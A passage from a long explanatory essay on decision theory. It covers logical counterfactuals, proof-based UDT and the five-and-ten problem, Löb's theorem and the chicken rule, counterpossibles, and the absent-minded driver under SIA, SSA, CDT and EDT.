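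Shpitser's three-variable example shows that conditional independence does not always determine the arrows. *Operationalizing FDT* concedes this but argues that real causal graphs are rich enough to contain other clues. For example, suppose a fourth variable d is correlated with b, and that a and d are independent until one learns b and correlated afterwards. Two independent causes of the same event behave like this. If an alarm goes off and there was no burglar, a fire becomes more likely. So a and d must both point into b. If c also pointed into b, a and c would be independent before one learned b, and they are not, so the last arrow runs from b to c. This method assumes that the graph includes every common cause and that no independence is a coincidence, and such a d may not be available.

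Mathematical facts present another difficulty, because an agent may already know them. Someone who knows that 123 × 456 is 56,088 is sure of what both calculators will show, so her beliefs contain no correlation between them that would let her infer a common cause. She needs some way to forget the answer while remembering how other facts depend on it. *Operationalizing FDT* suggests returning to an earlier state of her beliefs. If she uses a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, she could use the probabilities it assigned before it worked out the answer.

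Another suggestion does not require forgetting. Roughly, two facts count as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure, so that proving both together takes less than the sum of the separate proofs. The actual proposal replaces proofs with heuristic arguments, because people can be confident of mathematical claims they have not proved. A reader pointed out that this seems to detect only positive dependence. Two claims can also be negatively dependent, which means that they are less likely to be true together than if they were independent:

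P(A & B) < P(A) · P(B)

But a proof of both claims never needs to be much longer than the two separate proofs combined. Having a proof of A cannot make B harder to prove, so the measure cannot reflect that A counts against B.

In practice, *Operationalizing FDT* recommends guessing a graph, checking it against the conditional dependencies, and revising it until it matches them. It admits that a proper formalisation would have to remove the guess.

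If the definition worked, logical causation would no longer be a primitive, since it would follow from probabilities (or from facts about proofs). But the definition gives no reason to cut arrows when choosing, so an evidentialist could accept the resulting graph as a summary of her probabilities and still refuse to cut any.

Deleting the arrows into a decision makes a difference. Suppose two agents on distant planets each consult the same difficult theorem before deciding whether to cooperate, and neither yet knows its content. In a graph with the theorem upstream of both decisions, intervening on one decision deletes its incoming arrows and leaves the other decision unchanged. Conditioning on one decision keeps the arrows, so it changes the probability that the theorem favours cooperation, and therefore the probability that the other agent cooperates. *Operationalizing FDT* also expects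 a version that keeps the incoming arrows to be more likely to cooperate with distant agents on evidential grounds, but it does not settle which version is better.

### What the 2009 algorithm leaves open

UDT1 has no graph, but it doesn't follow that it conditions. *Towards a New Decision Theory* does not say how M's distributions over histories, P_Y for each output Y, are related to one another. An evidentialist would derive them all from a single probability function:

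P_Y(E) = P(E | S(X) = Y)

A causal theorist would use P(E | do(S(X) = Y)) instead. Either reading fits Dai's rule for choosing.

One can see what the evidential reading adds by averaging. If each P_Y is a conditional probability, the overall probability of a history is

P(E) = Σ P(S(X) = Y) · P_Y(E)

where the sum runs over the outputs Y. For this to make sense, S needs a probability for each of its own outputs, as Jeffrey's agent has for her acts. Dai's algorithm never mentions such probabilities. It doesn't mention a causal graph either, which the causal reading would need.

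Dai's wording in the post is ambiguous. He asks for the consequences of returning Y "instead of" Z and says that the choice of output must "affect" equivalent programs, which sounds causal or counterfactual. In his version of counterfactual mugging, S should pay if choosing to pay "makes it more likely" that the routine predicts payment. An evidentialist can read this as a claim about conditional probability, and a follower of Yudkowsky can read it as a claim about an intervention on a logical node. On Yudkowsky's interpretation, UDT has a weighting of possible universes that it never updates and a causal structure for each universe, and it calculates the counterfactual consequences of setting the output. Dai replied that the part about causal graphs did not sound like UDT1, and asked whether the two were equivalent.

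Dai's comment about a provisional axiom is the best evidence of what he had in mind. On that account, UDT is evidentialist because it leaves every correlation in place, but it is not quite EDT. EDT conditions using a probability function the agent already has, while Dai's procedure adds an axiom and recomputes the probabilities. The two should agree for an ideal reasoner with coherent probabilities for mathematical claims, provided the supposed output has a probability above zero. But S is deterministic, so such a reasoner would already know what S returns, and every other output would have probability zero. The evidential reading therefore works only for an agent who is uncertain of her own output.

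### Evidence from a choice without updating

If UDT takes its choice as evidence, it may seem odd that it refuses to take its observations as evidence. But the agent conditions on a choice only as a supposition. She does it once for each option, compares the results and discards the suppositions. An observation is the same for all the options, and an agent who updates on it never returns to the possibilities it rules out. On the evidential reading, the difference between updateful EDT and UDT1 is one clause in the condition:

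EDT: Σ P(E | S(X) = Y, and S has received X) · U(E)

UDT1: Σ P(E | S(X) = Y) · U(E)

Here the sums run over possible histories E of the world. In UDT1's formula, X appears only in a claim about what S returns on input X, which can be true even in a history where S never receives that input. In counterfactual mugging, "S returns 'give $100' on the input 'heads'" is true or false regardless of how the coin lands, so supposing it leaves the probability of tails at one half. EDT's extra clause reduces that probability to zero.

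*Operationalizing FDT* makes the same separation within a causal graph. It treats whether to cut the arrows into the choice and whether to forget what lies downstream of it as separate questions. The table applies the four possible combinations to the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees a million.

| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
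|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | takes both boxes | takes one box |
| Leave incoming arrows | takes both boxes (EDT) | takes one box |

The contents of the box are downstream of the agent's choice, because they depend on what her algorithm does on seeing them. If she forgets what she saw, supposing that she takes one box makes a full box likely again. Cutting the arrows makes no difference in this problem. Yudkowsky intended TDT to cut them and also to recompute any known consequences of its output, which puts it in the top right.

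An agent who forgets only the observations downstream of her choice is not updateless. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is not downstream of anything she decides, so she would remember that it landed heads and keep her $100. She would also need a causal graph to know what to forget. UDT1 doesn't need one for this purpose, because it never conditions on the observation.

There is also a positive reason for an evidentialist not to update. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. She cannot remember any earlier waking. According to one popular view, she should give tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, because tails produces twice as many wakings. Suppose that at each waking she can accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she accepts now, she can expect to accept at any other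 waking too, so tails would win her $2 in all. EDT combined with the 2/3 gives the bet a value of

2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 ≈ $0.33

and she accepts. Over many repetitions of the experiment, however, half the tosses win her $2 and half lose her $3, an average loss of $0.50. She has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the effect of her choice. If she leaves the probability at one half, she gets −$0.50 and declines.

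*Operationalizing FDT* says that FDT has the same problem by default, since it also credits one decision with what many agents do. To fix this, the paper proposes that the agent never update on observations, though she may still learn from her own mathematical reasoning. It says the resulting boundary is arbitrary, because an agent may use the product of 123 and 456 if she works it out in her head, but not if she reads it off a calculator, since that counts as an observation.

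## The five-and-ten problem: reasoning from a choice that will not be made

An agent using UDT has to work out what would follow from each possible output of its algorithm, including those the algorithm will not return. The simplest way to do this is with the material conditional of logic, which involves neither causes nor times. But a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, and an agent that relies on it may take a $5 bill when it could have taken a $10 bill.

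### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, built a version of UDT on plain conditionals. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), a world program runs the agent and returns a utility, and the agent can read its own code and the world's. The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if my output is a, then the utility is u". It then returns the output a with the highest u it has found. In Newcomb's problem, the world's code implies that the utility is 1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and 1,000 if it takes both. The agent can prove this without examining its own code, so it takes one box.

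This is proof-based UDT, also called *ambient decision theory* on LessWrong, a variant in which formal logic replaces Dai's mathematical intuition, M. The proofs also serve some of the purposes for which Yudkowsky used a causal graph. If the world contains another program equivalent to the agent, a proof about the payoff can establish that equivalence, so nobody has to label the copies beforehand.

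*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a similar agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with possible payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst and checks whether any action provably leads to each. Neither action provably gives 3, because the copies always make the same move. Cooperating provably gives 2, so the agent cooperates.

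### A proof that makes itself true

Now suppose the world program offers a $5 bill and a $10 bill and returns the amount taken. Let A be the agent's output and U the utility. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that looks for a proof, for some x greater than y, of

if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so is better, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

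To see why, let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. It then takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true as well, because A is not 10. So if P is provable, P is true.

Concluding from this that P is provable requires Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. The theorem applies to systems rich enough to describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can therefore prove that a statement is true if provable only when it can also prove the statement itself.

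Löb's proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". If the system proves L, it also proves that L is provable, and together these give P. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P". Combining the two gives "if L is provable, then P", which is L. The system has therefore proved L, so it also proves that L is provable, and P follows.

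In the case of the two bills, the agent's formal system can reproduce the reasoning about what the agent would do with a proof of P. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Because it does not take the $10, "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10" are both vacuously true. More thought will not correct the choice, since P is true and the agent has made no logical error. Unlike Drescher's agent, which overrated the worse action, this agent underrates the better one.

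The argument assumes that the agent will find a proof if one exists, and that it can prove this about itself. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies the self-knowledge that an agent needs if it evaluates each action separately. For example, it has to know that it would find a proof that $10 leads to 0 before any proof that $10 leads to something else. Limiting the search does not reliably remove the danger. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources. The same result also allows programs that write proofs about each other to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

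The agent in *Embedded Agency* is biased by design, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. An agent that tries short proofs first, and has no such bias, takes the $10. But Slepnev showed in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that an agent that prefers short proofs can still find the spurious one first. If the world program runs a long computation before paying out the $10, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because it need not cover that part of the code.

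Assigning probabilities to plain conditionals does not solve the problem. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a world that pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. M, which assigns the probabilities, gives 99% to "if the output is 1, the utility is 1" and 99% to "if the output is 2, the utility is 5". The agent therefore returns 2, which makes both statements true. One therefore cannot detect a bad M by checking whether it gives high probabilities to false statements.

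### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a repair, which Slepnev set out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent follows three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. For each action, find a utility that provably follows from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose the system proved "if A = 10 then U = 0". From the world's code it also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10". U cannot have both values, so the system would prove that A is not 10. The agent would then take the $10, making that conclusion false. A sound system proves nothing false, so it cannot prove the misleading conditional. Löb's theorem no longer yields a proof of P either, because such a proof would now lead the agent to take the $10 and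 make P false. The agent therefore never acts on its first step, and it chooses the $10 by comparing utilities in the ordinary way.

An agent can have this protection without a separate step. If Slepnev's 2010 agent could prove early enough in its search that it would not take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to a utility of a million. It would then take the $10, contradicting the proof. Benson-Tilsen studied agents that test possible utilities for each action in a set order and stop at the first one they can prove. If such an agent starts with 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, it takes the $5. He showed that the order guarantees the best action, whatever the payoffs, if and only if it starts every action with a utility at least as high as any the agent could actually get. Any action that the agent provably would not take then looks ideal, which has the same effect as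 playing chicken.

This repair makes strong assumptions. The agent needs an oracle that can determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no ordinary computer can do in general. The formal system must be sound, but it cannot prove its own soundness. The agent must also be able to derive a utility for each action. Slepnev wrote that he had "no foothold at all" on games in which the players' payoffs differ.

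The chicken rule fails in a problem whose payoffs depend on what the system can prove. Suppose the large bill is worth $10 unless the system proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worth nothing. Since the system is sound, an agent that took the bill would get $10. But the system cannot rule out that it is unsound and that the agent takes the bill because of the chicken rule. Using Löb's theorem again, it proves that this is the only way the agent could take the bill. It therefore proves "if A = 10 then U = 0", and the agent takes the $5.

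The rule also protects only an agent that follows it. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". Suppose someone uses proof-based UDT to find the best action for this program, and considers "Medium" first. The program provably never returns "Medium", so "if it returns 'Medium', the payoff is 3" is provable, and UDT ranks "Medium" best. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a similar difficulty with an agent who always pictures a number just before choosing it. Someone with her brain scans could show that she will choose 5, but it still seems to make sense for that person to ask what she would have got by choosing 10.

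Benson-Tilsen himself finds the repair unattractive because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He also says it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule.

### Acts of probability zero

EDT does not use plain conditionals, but it has a parallel fault. If an agent is certain that she will not perform A, then P(A) = 0, and

P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A) = 0/0

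so EDT gives the act no value at all. UDT on the evidential reading inherits the problem if the agent can work out her own output.

CDT avoids this particular fault because it sets the act directly by intervention and never divides by the act's probability. But it still needs a source for the equations that describe the act's effects. Under Sjölander's consistency condition, setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. This ties the equations to the facts only for the act the agent actually performs.

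Some probability theorists treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so that it can exist even when P(A) = 0. This helps with acts that are certain not to happen but involve no contradiction. It doesn't help if the agent knows that an act contradicts the mathematics of her own program, because the usual version of the approach gives everything probability 1 conditional on a contradiction.

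A more common suggestion is that real agents are never certain what they will do, because their hardware might fail. The conditional probabilities are then defined, but they may be the wrong ones. Suppose an agent is sure that she would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits, and that repairs would cost $8. Conditional on taking the $10, she expects to net $2, so she takes the $5. Taking the $10 is a sign of damage only because she takes the $5 whenever her circuits work.

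One of Slepnev's readers proposed assuming a small probability that something replaces the agent with a program that acts at random. Slepnev objected that the different copies of the agent would then have to use correlated randomness. Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent, each copy acts at random 1% of the time, and the program otherwise takes both boxes. If the two copies randomise separately, an agent who takes one box by accident has only a 0.5% chance of a full box:

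one box: 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

both boxes: 0.005 × $1,001,000 + 0.995 × $1,000 = $6,000

Two-boxing looks better by $1,000, just as in CDT, whether the program normally takes one box or two. When the copies randomise separately, the act is no longer evidence about the prediction, much as under an intervention. If the copies always randomised together, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. But in a prisoner's dilemma between agents on different planets, there is no reason to expect their random choices to match.

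An agent could also learn from experience by deliberately acting at random now and then, which *Embedded Agency* calls epsilon-exploration. For this to work, she must not be able to predict when she will do it. Even then, a random act may have different consequences from a settled habit. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read her source code. A rare, random theft might benefit her, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly, but he would not hire her if her policy were to steal. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains that without exploration, an agent who uses a logical inductor need not learn to take the $10, because she never observes the results of actions she does not take.

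Playing chicken has a probabilistic version, in which the agent immediately performs any act to which it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this rule may raise the act's probability only to an infinitesimal.

### The case for logical counterfactuals

In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein concluded from such difficulties that decision theory needed an account of counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose "if" part is impossible. The logical counterfactuals that UDT needs are counterpossibles. People seem able to reason from impossible suppositions. For example, if P equalled NP, much of the internet's cryptography would fail, and this would still seem true after a proof that P and NP differ. Formal logic cannot distinguish this claim from a silly one with the same "if" part, because everything follows from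 a contradiction.

Soares and Fallenstein considered two ways to make the distinction. One was a graph of computations and physical events, like Yudkowsky's. Building it would require recognising the agent's algorithm even in obfuscated code, and representing an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The other was proof-based UDT, but its evaluation of the program that always returns "Low" shows that provable conditionals are not always the right ones. They were not sure that a satisfactory method existed.

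One of Slepnev's readers suggested that a conditional is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part or to prove its "then" part outright. Slepnev answered that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer. Whether a conditional is a good guide to action should not depend on how the axioms are written.

On the orthodox account of counterfactuals, which the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson (not Sandgren's co-author) defends, all counterpossibles (counterfactuals with impossible antecedents) are true. On this view, if whales could not have been fish, it is true both that they would behave differently if they were fish and that they would behave just the same. Someone who accepts this can still study logical uncertainty, but cannot choose between outputs by asking which counterpossibles are true.

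### Kocurek's criticism

Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents do not need counterpossibles. "The agent's decision algorithm" can refer to the function she actually uses, or to whichever function she would be using in the situation being considered. "The number of planets" is ambiguous in a similar way. The number eight could not have been seven, but there could have been seven planets. Likewise, a given function could not have returned a different output on the same input, but the agent could have used a different function.

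Under FDT, she can therefore consider what would happen if she used an algorithm that returned A, which is possible. Kocurek says the two readings differ unless she is certain which function she uses and would remain certain of it while supposing a different output. Humans rarely meet this condition. Artificial agents with access to their own source code might, and Kocurek notes that FDT's advocates developed the theory with such agents in mind.

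*two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* makes a similar proposal for agents who do know their code. When we suppose that the agent has a different policy, we also suppose that her source code is different. The post defends this approach because it involves no logical incoherence. The post's other alternative is to use plain conditionals, which it says would probably require the chicken rule.

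Supposing that the agent ran different code removes the contradiction but leaves open what else would change. In Newcomb's problem, it is natural to assume that the predictor would have read the new program. But when an agent plays against a copy of herself on another planet, the supposition does not determine whether the copy's code would change too. Holding the copy's code fixed leads to defection, while keeping the two programs identical leads to cooperation.

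Kocurek thinks the problem can be solved for agents who do need counterpossibles. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, including some that add impossible worlds and some that extend causal models with mathematical nodes. Schwarz had objected that supposing an impossibility could break the laws of probability, because if one supposes both B and not-B, each seems to have probability 1, although their probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that one can reason about impossible suppositions by reinterpreting the words in them. The agent's word "not" may differ in meaning from the theorist's, so the theorist can use a coherent probability function to describe an agent who is certain of both B and what she calls "not-B".

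This answers the charge of incoherence, but an agent still cannot conclude from it that the larger bill would be worth $10. Many reinterpretations make "A = 10" true, including some that make the bill worthless. Kocurek acknowledges that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on context, and that in this sense the problem remains.

### What has to stay fixed

Recent work tends to supply the missing dependencies directly. Classical game theory assumes that when one player changes her policy, the others keep theirs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops this assumption because agents' policies may be functionally related, and it builds the possible relations into its method for evaluating policy changes. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can then be an equilibrium, depending on which relations the theorist includes.

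Logical entailment alone is not enough to guide action, even when the supposition is possible. Pruss (2026), in *Action-guiding counterfactuals*, imagines someone who by her nature cannot lie and knows all about human affairs. If she said that there was no poverty, it would follow that there was none, but it would be absurd for her to say so in order to abolish poverty. An evidentialist can reply that she knows there is poverty, so she gives probability zero to saying there is none. EDT then avoids the absurd advice, but only because it leaves the value of that option undefined.

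Avoiding the absurdity in Pruss's example requires keeping the amount of poverty fixed while varying what she says. The problem with the two bills requires keeping the payout rule fixed while varying the output. In Newcomb's problem, FDT keeps the predictor's method fixed and lets the prediction vary. Logic doesn't determine what to keep fixed and what to vary. "If A = 10 then U = 10" is equivalent to "if U is not 10, then A is not 10", and neither form shows which fact depends on the other.

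This is the role of arrows in a causal graph. TDT and Kocurek's version of FDT are both CDT with an output in place of an act. A logical counterfactual, as FDT uses it, has the direction of a causal relation and the same need for a rule about what to keep fixed, though it does not require physical influence. It is fair to call it a causal notion extended to mathematics, and it remains a primitive unless the dependencies can be defined in terms of something else, as *Operationalizing FDT* attempts to do.

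Proof-based UDT and a UDT that conditions on its output can do without this notion only while the agent cannot determine in advance what it will do. The chicken rule keeps the agent from knowing this by making it act contrary to any proof about its choice. If an agent always takes the $5 and knows it, neither theory gives a value for taking the $10.

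## The absent-minded driver: deciding without knowing which occasion it is

Most of the agents so far could say "now" and mean one definite occasion. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who can't. She is in a bar, planning her drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to her), the second leads home (worth 4), and if she passes both she has to spend the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed the other.

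### The plan made in the bar

Her plan has to prescribe the same behaviour at both junctions. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. She can do better by randomising separately at each junction. If she continues with probability p each time, the plan is worth

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the best plan is p = 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Even tossing a fair coin at each junction is worth 1.25. Randomising helps because the driver is absent-minded in the technical sense that she can face the same decision twice on one trip without telling the two occasions apart. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an agent who is not absent-minded in this sense always has a deterministic plan at least as good as any randomised one.

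The calculation compares complete trips without using the driver's current location. Dai made this point in a 2009 LessWrong post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, where he wrote the trip as a world program for UDT1, his algorithm from the same year. The program runs the agent's code S on a random string at the first junction, and on another random string at the second if S continues. It doesn't represent the probability of being at the first junction. The average payoff is highest if S returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings.

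The formula for V stays the same if the two occasions belong to different people. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation in which the decision maker is an organisation that has to send the same instruction to several agents.

### Second thoughts at the junction

Suppose the driver cannot randomise and has planned always to continue. She reaches a junction and considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while her plan is worth 1, so she wants to exit, although her preferences haven't changed and she always knew she would reach a junction. But if she is a driver who exits, she can't have passed the first junction, so she must be at it now and ought to continue.

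Randomising does not remove the conflict. Let α be her probability of being at the first junction. If she now reconsiders p, she might value it at

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

because at the second junction only one choice remains. The best p is (7α − 3)/6α, which equals 2/3 only if she is certain of being at the first junction. A driver who follows the best plan reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, which suggests α = 0.6. With that figure she would rather continue with probability 1/3. The only plan she would not revise in this way is p = 4/9, and that is worth about 1.19, less than tossing a coin.

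The second formula rests on a temporal assumption. The driver applies her new p to the present junction and any later one, but not to an earlier one, since α still reflects her old plan. Yet if she is at the second junction, the reasoning that changes her plan now should also have changed it at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein trace the problem to Savage's framework, in which states do not depend on acts. "I am at the second junction" is not such a state, because whether she gets there depends on how she chooses at junctions.

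### Two rules for uncertainty about one's place

To reason from the junction, the driver needs a rule for setting α. Philosophers have two main candidates, which also give different answers in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) weights each possible occasion by how often the agent can expect to be in it. The driver reaches the first junction once per trip and the second p times on average, so the probability α that he is at the first is 1/(1 + p). Under the same rule, Sleeping Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/3.

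The relevant version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) takes the complete histories in which the agent faces her present situation and, if there are other histories, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It then divides each history's probability equally among the occasions in it that look like the present one. A trip that ends at the first exit has one such occasion and any other trip has two, so α = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. Under SSA, Sleeping Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2. For a driver who follows the best plan, α is 3/5 under SIA and 2/3 under SSA. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls the SIA rule generalised thirding and the SSA rule generalised double halving, after their answers about Beauty.

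Piccione and Rubinstein considered both rules, under other names, and did not commit to either, but they showed how to exploit an agent who uses SSA. In a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, an agent who assigns heads a probability of 1/2 will accept a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If someone offers it at every waking, she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 half the time. The argument assumes, however, that she evaluates each bet separately. An evidentialist would reason that if she accepts now she also accepts at the other waking, so the bet is worth 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45. She would decline, so whether a rule can be exploited depends on the decision theory used with it.

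### Counting each occasion once

A CDT driver who considers exiting changes only her present choice. She assumes that on any other occasion she follows her plan, whatever she does now. With SIA, her options are worth

exit: 4 × p/(1 + p) = 4p/(1 + p)

continue: (4 − 3p) × 1/(1 + p) + 1 × p/(1 + p) = (4 − 2p)/(1 + p)

These are equal exactly when p = 2/3, and both are then worth 8/5. If she planned to continue more often than that, she would prefer to exit now, and if she planned to continue less often, she would prefer to continue. So the plan she made in the bar is the only one she would not want to change.

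An EDT driver treats her choice of p as evidence about what she does at both junctions. The trip that ends at home has probability p(1 − p), which SSA splits equally between being at the first junction and being at the second. The payoff is 4 in both cases, so the two halves add up to 4p(1 − p). The motel adds p² in the same way, and the total is 4p − 3p², the value of the plan as seen from the bar. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, set out this calculation in the discussion of Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) and credited Rachael Briggs and Schwarz with the same point.

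Dai remarked that splitting the probabilities and then adding them up again achieves nothing. Oesterheld agreed that it makes no mathematical sense, and said its only purpose was to include the beliefs about one's location that people expect in EDT. So an evidentialist with one kind of decision to make can ask where she is now, but the answer does not affect the result of her calculation.

If she uses SIA instead, trips with two junctions get double weight and she maximises (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest when p is about 0.53, but her actual expected payoff there is only 1.28. A reader of Dai's 2009 post pointed out the mistake, which is that a trip past both junctions involves two decisions but pays off only once.

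This is the same double counting that made an evidentialist Sleeping Beauty accept a losing bet. To win $1 on tails at each waking, she should risk at most $2 on heads, because she wins twice on tails. EDT already counts both wins, and SIA also doubles the odds of tails, so with both she will risk up to $4. *Operationalizing FDT* gives the same 4:1 odds for this combination. The other combinations work out as follows.

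| | Most that Beauty will risk on heads | Driver's p |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | $2 | 2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | $2 | 2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | $4 | 0.53 |
| CDT with SSA | $1 | 0.74 |

The last column gives the p that the driver would choose under EDT, or the p that she would not depart from under CDT. A history with two occasions has to get its extra weight exactly once. SIA adds this weight through the agent's probabilities, while EDT adds it through the consequences of her choice. The first two rows each include one of these, the third includes both, and the last includes neither.

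### Plans that pass the test

The best plan agrees with CDT with SIA whatever the driver's payoffs are, and Jessica Taylor proved a more general result in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). In these environments, an agent repeatedly makes an observation and acts on it without remembering earlier ones, until the process ends with a payoff. The driver's trip is an example, and so are Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent. A policy passes the CDT-with-SIA test if every action it gives positive probability looks at least as good as the alternatives to an agent who follows CDT, uses SIA and expects to keep to the policy on all other occasions. Taylor proved that every policy with the highest ex ante expected utility passes this test.

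For the driver, continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), and the numerator is the slope of V. In general, when an agent shifts a little probability from one action to another after some observation, the policy's value changes in proportion to a sum over the states she might be in. Each term is the gain from switching once in that state, multiplied by the number of times she expects to be in it. SIA's probabilities are proportional to those expected numbers. So if CDT with SIA favours a switch, a small shift towards it would raise the policy's value, which means the policy wasn't the best.

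Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same thing in 1997. They imagined that the driver has a "twin-self" at the other junction who sticks to the plan whatever she decides now. They found this assumption as natural as the opposite one, that she would make the same choice at the other junction as she makes now, and thought neither was always right. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in a paper also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, proposed a similar test and concluded that there was no paradox, because planning and acting involve different considerations.

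The converse of the theorem is false. In an example of Dai's, the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and passing both is worth 2. The value of a plan is then 1 − p + 2p², so the driver should always continue. But suppose her plan is always to exit. She is then certain that she is at the first junction, and if she continues just this once, she expects to exit at the second and get 0 instead of 1. The plan therefore passes the test, though it is worth half as much as the best one. The plan p = 1/4 also passes, because exiting and continuing are equally good given that plan, yet its value of 0.875 is the lowest of any plan. For plans that randomise, the test checks only that the slope of the value is zero, which is true at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

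Dai called this reasoning "obviously crazy", and as advice to a driver it is hard to defend. She knows that the same person decides at both junctions, yet treats the other decision as something she can't influence. EDT with SSA selects p = 1 directly. The test may still be useful as a search method. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Policies that pass the test are much easier to compute, and in the paper's experiments a solver that guaranteed the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. The paper seeks such methods partly for modelling AI agents under safety testing, which shouldn't be able to tell a simulation from the real world or remember earlier simulations.

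### When the agent cannot randomise

Taylor's theorem also requires that the agent can choose her probabilities freely. If the original driver has to choose between always exiting and always continuing, neither plan passes the test, although continuing is clearly better. *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) gives a starker example. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each time she can press a green button or do nothing. She gets $1,000 if at least two copies press and loses $1 for each copy that presses, so she gets $997 in all if she presses and nothing if she doesn't.

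According to CDT, she should not press. Her press would make a difference only if exactly one of the other two copies pressed, which never happens because they are alike. If both press, she gets the $1,000 anyway, and if neither does, she can't get it by pressing. Either way, pressing would only cost her a dollar.

Some readers replied that randomising would rescue CDT, and the theorem bears them out. If each copy presses with probability p, the agent's expected payoff is

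1,000 × (3p² − 2p³) − 3p

which is highest when p is about 0.9995. There is then a chance of about one in a thousand that exactly one of the other two copies presses, so pressing gains $1 on average, exactly what it costs. The best plan passes, but only because of a deliberate failure rate of one in two thousand. Never pressing passes too, and one reader pointed out that it does so more robustly, since the agent then strictly prefers not to press.

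In a variant, pressing is free unless exactly one copy presses, which costs $1. That can't happen to a deterministic agent. CDT still permits her to refrain, because it holds her choices on the other occasions fixed when she considers acting differently on this one, even if she knows that all the choices must match. If she expects the other copies to refrain, she therefore counts the $1 penalty against pressing. EDT tells her to press in both versions, because it compares three presses with none.

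### Can the three theories be one?

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski proposed that CDT with SIA, EDT with SSA and UDT1 might be equivalent if one describes decision problems as Taylor does. His main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, a small one holding $100 and a large one holding either $1,000 or nothing. Omega first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega fills both boxes for the real agent. Otherwise it leaves the large box empty.

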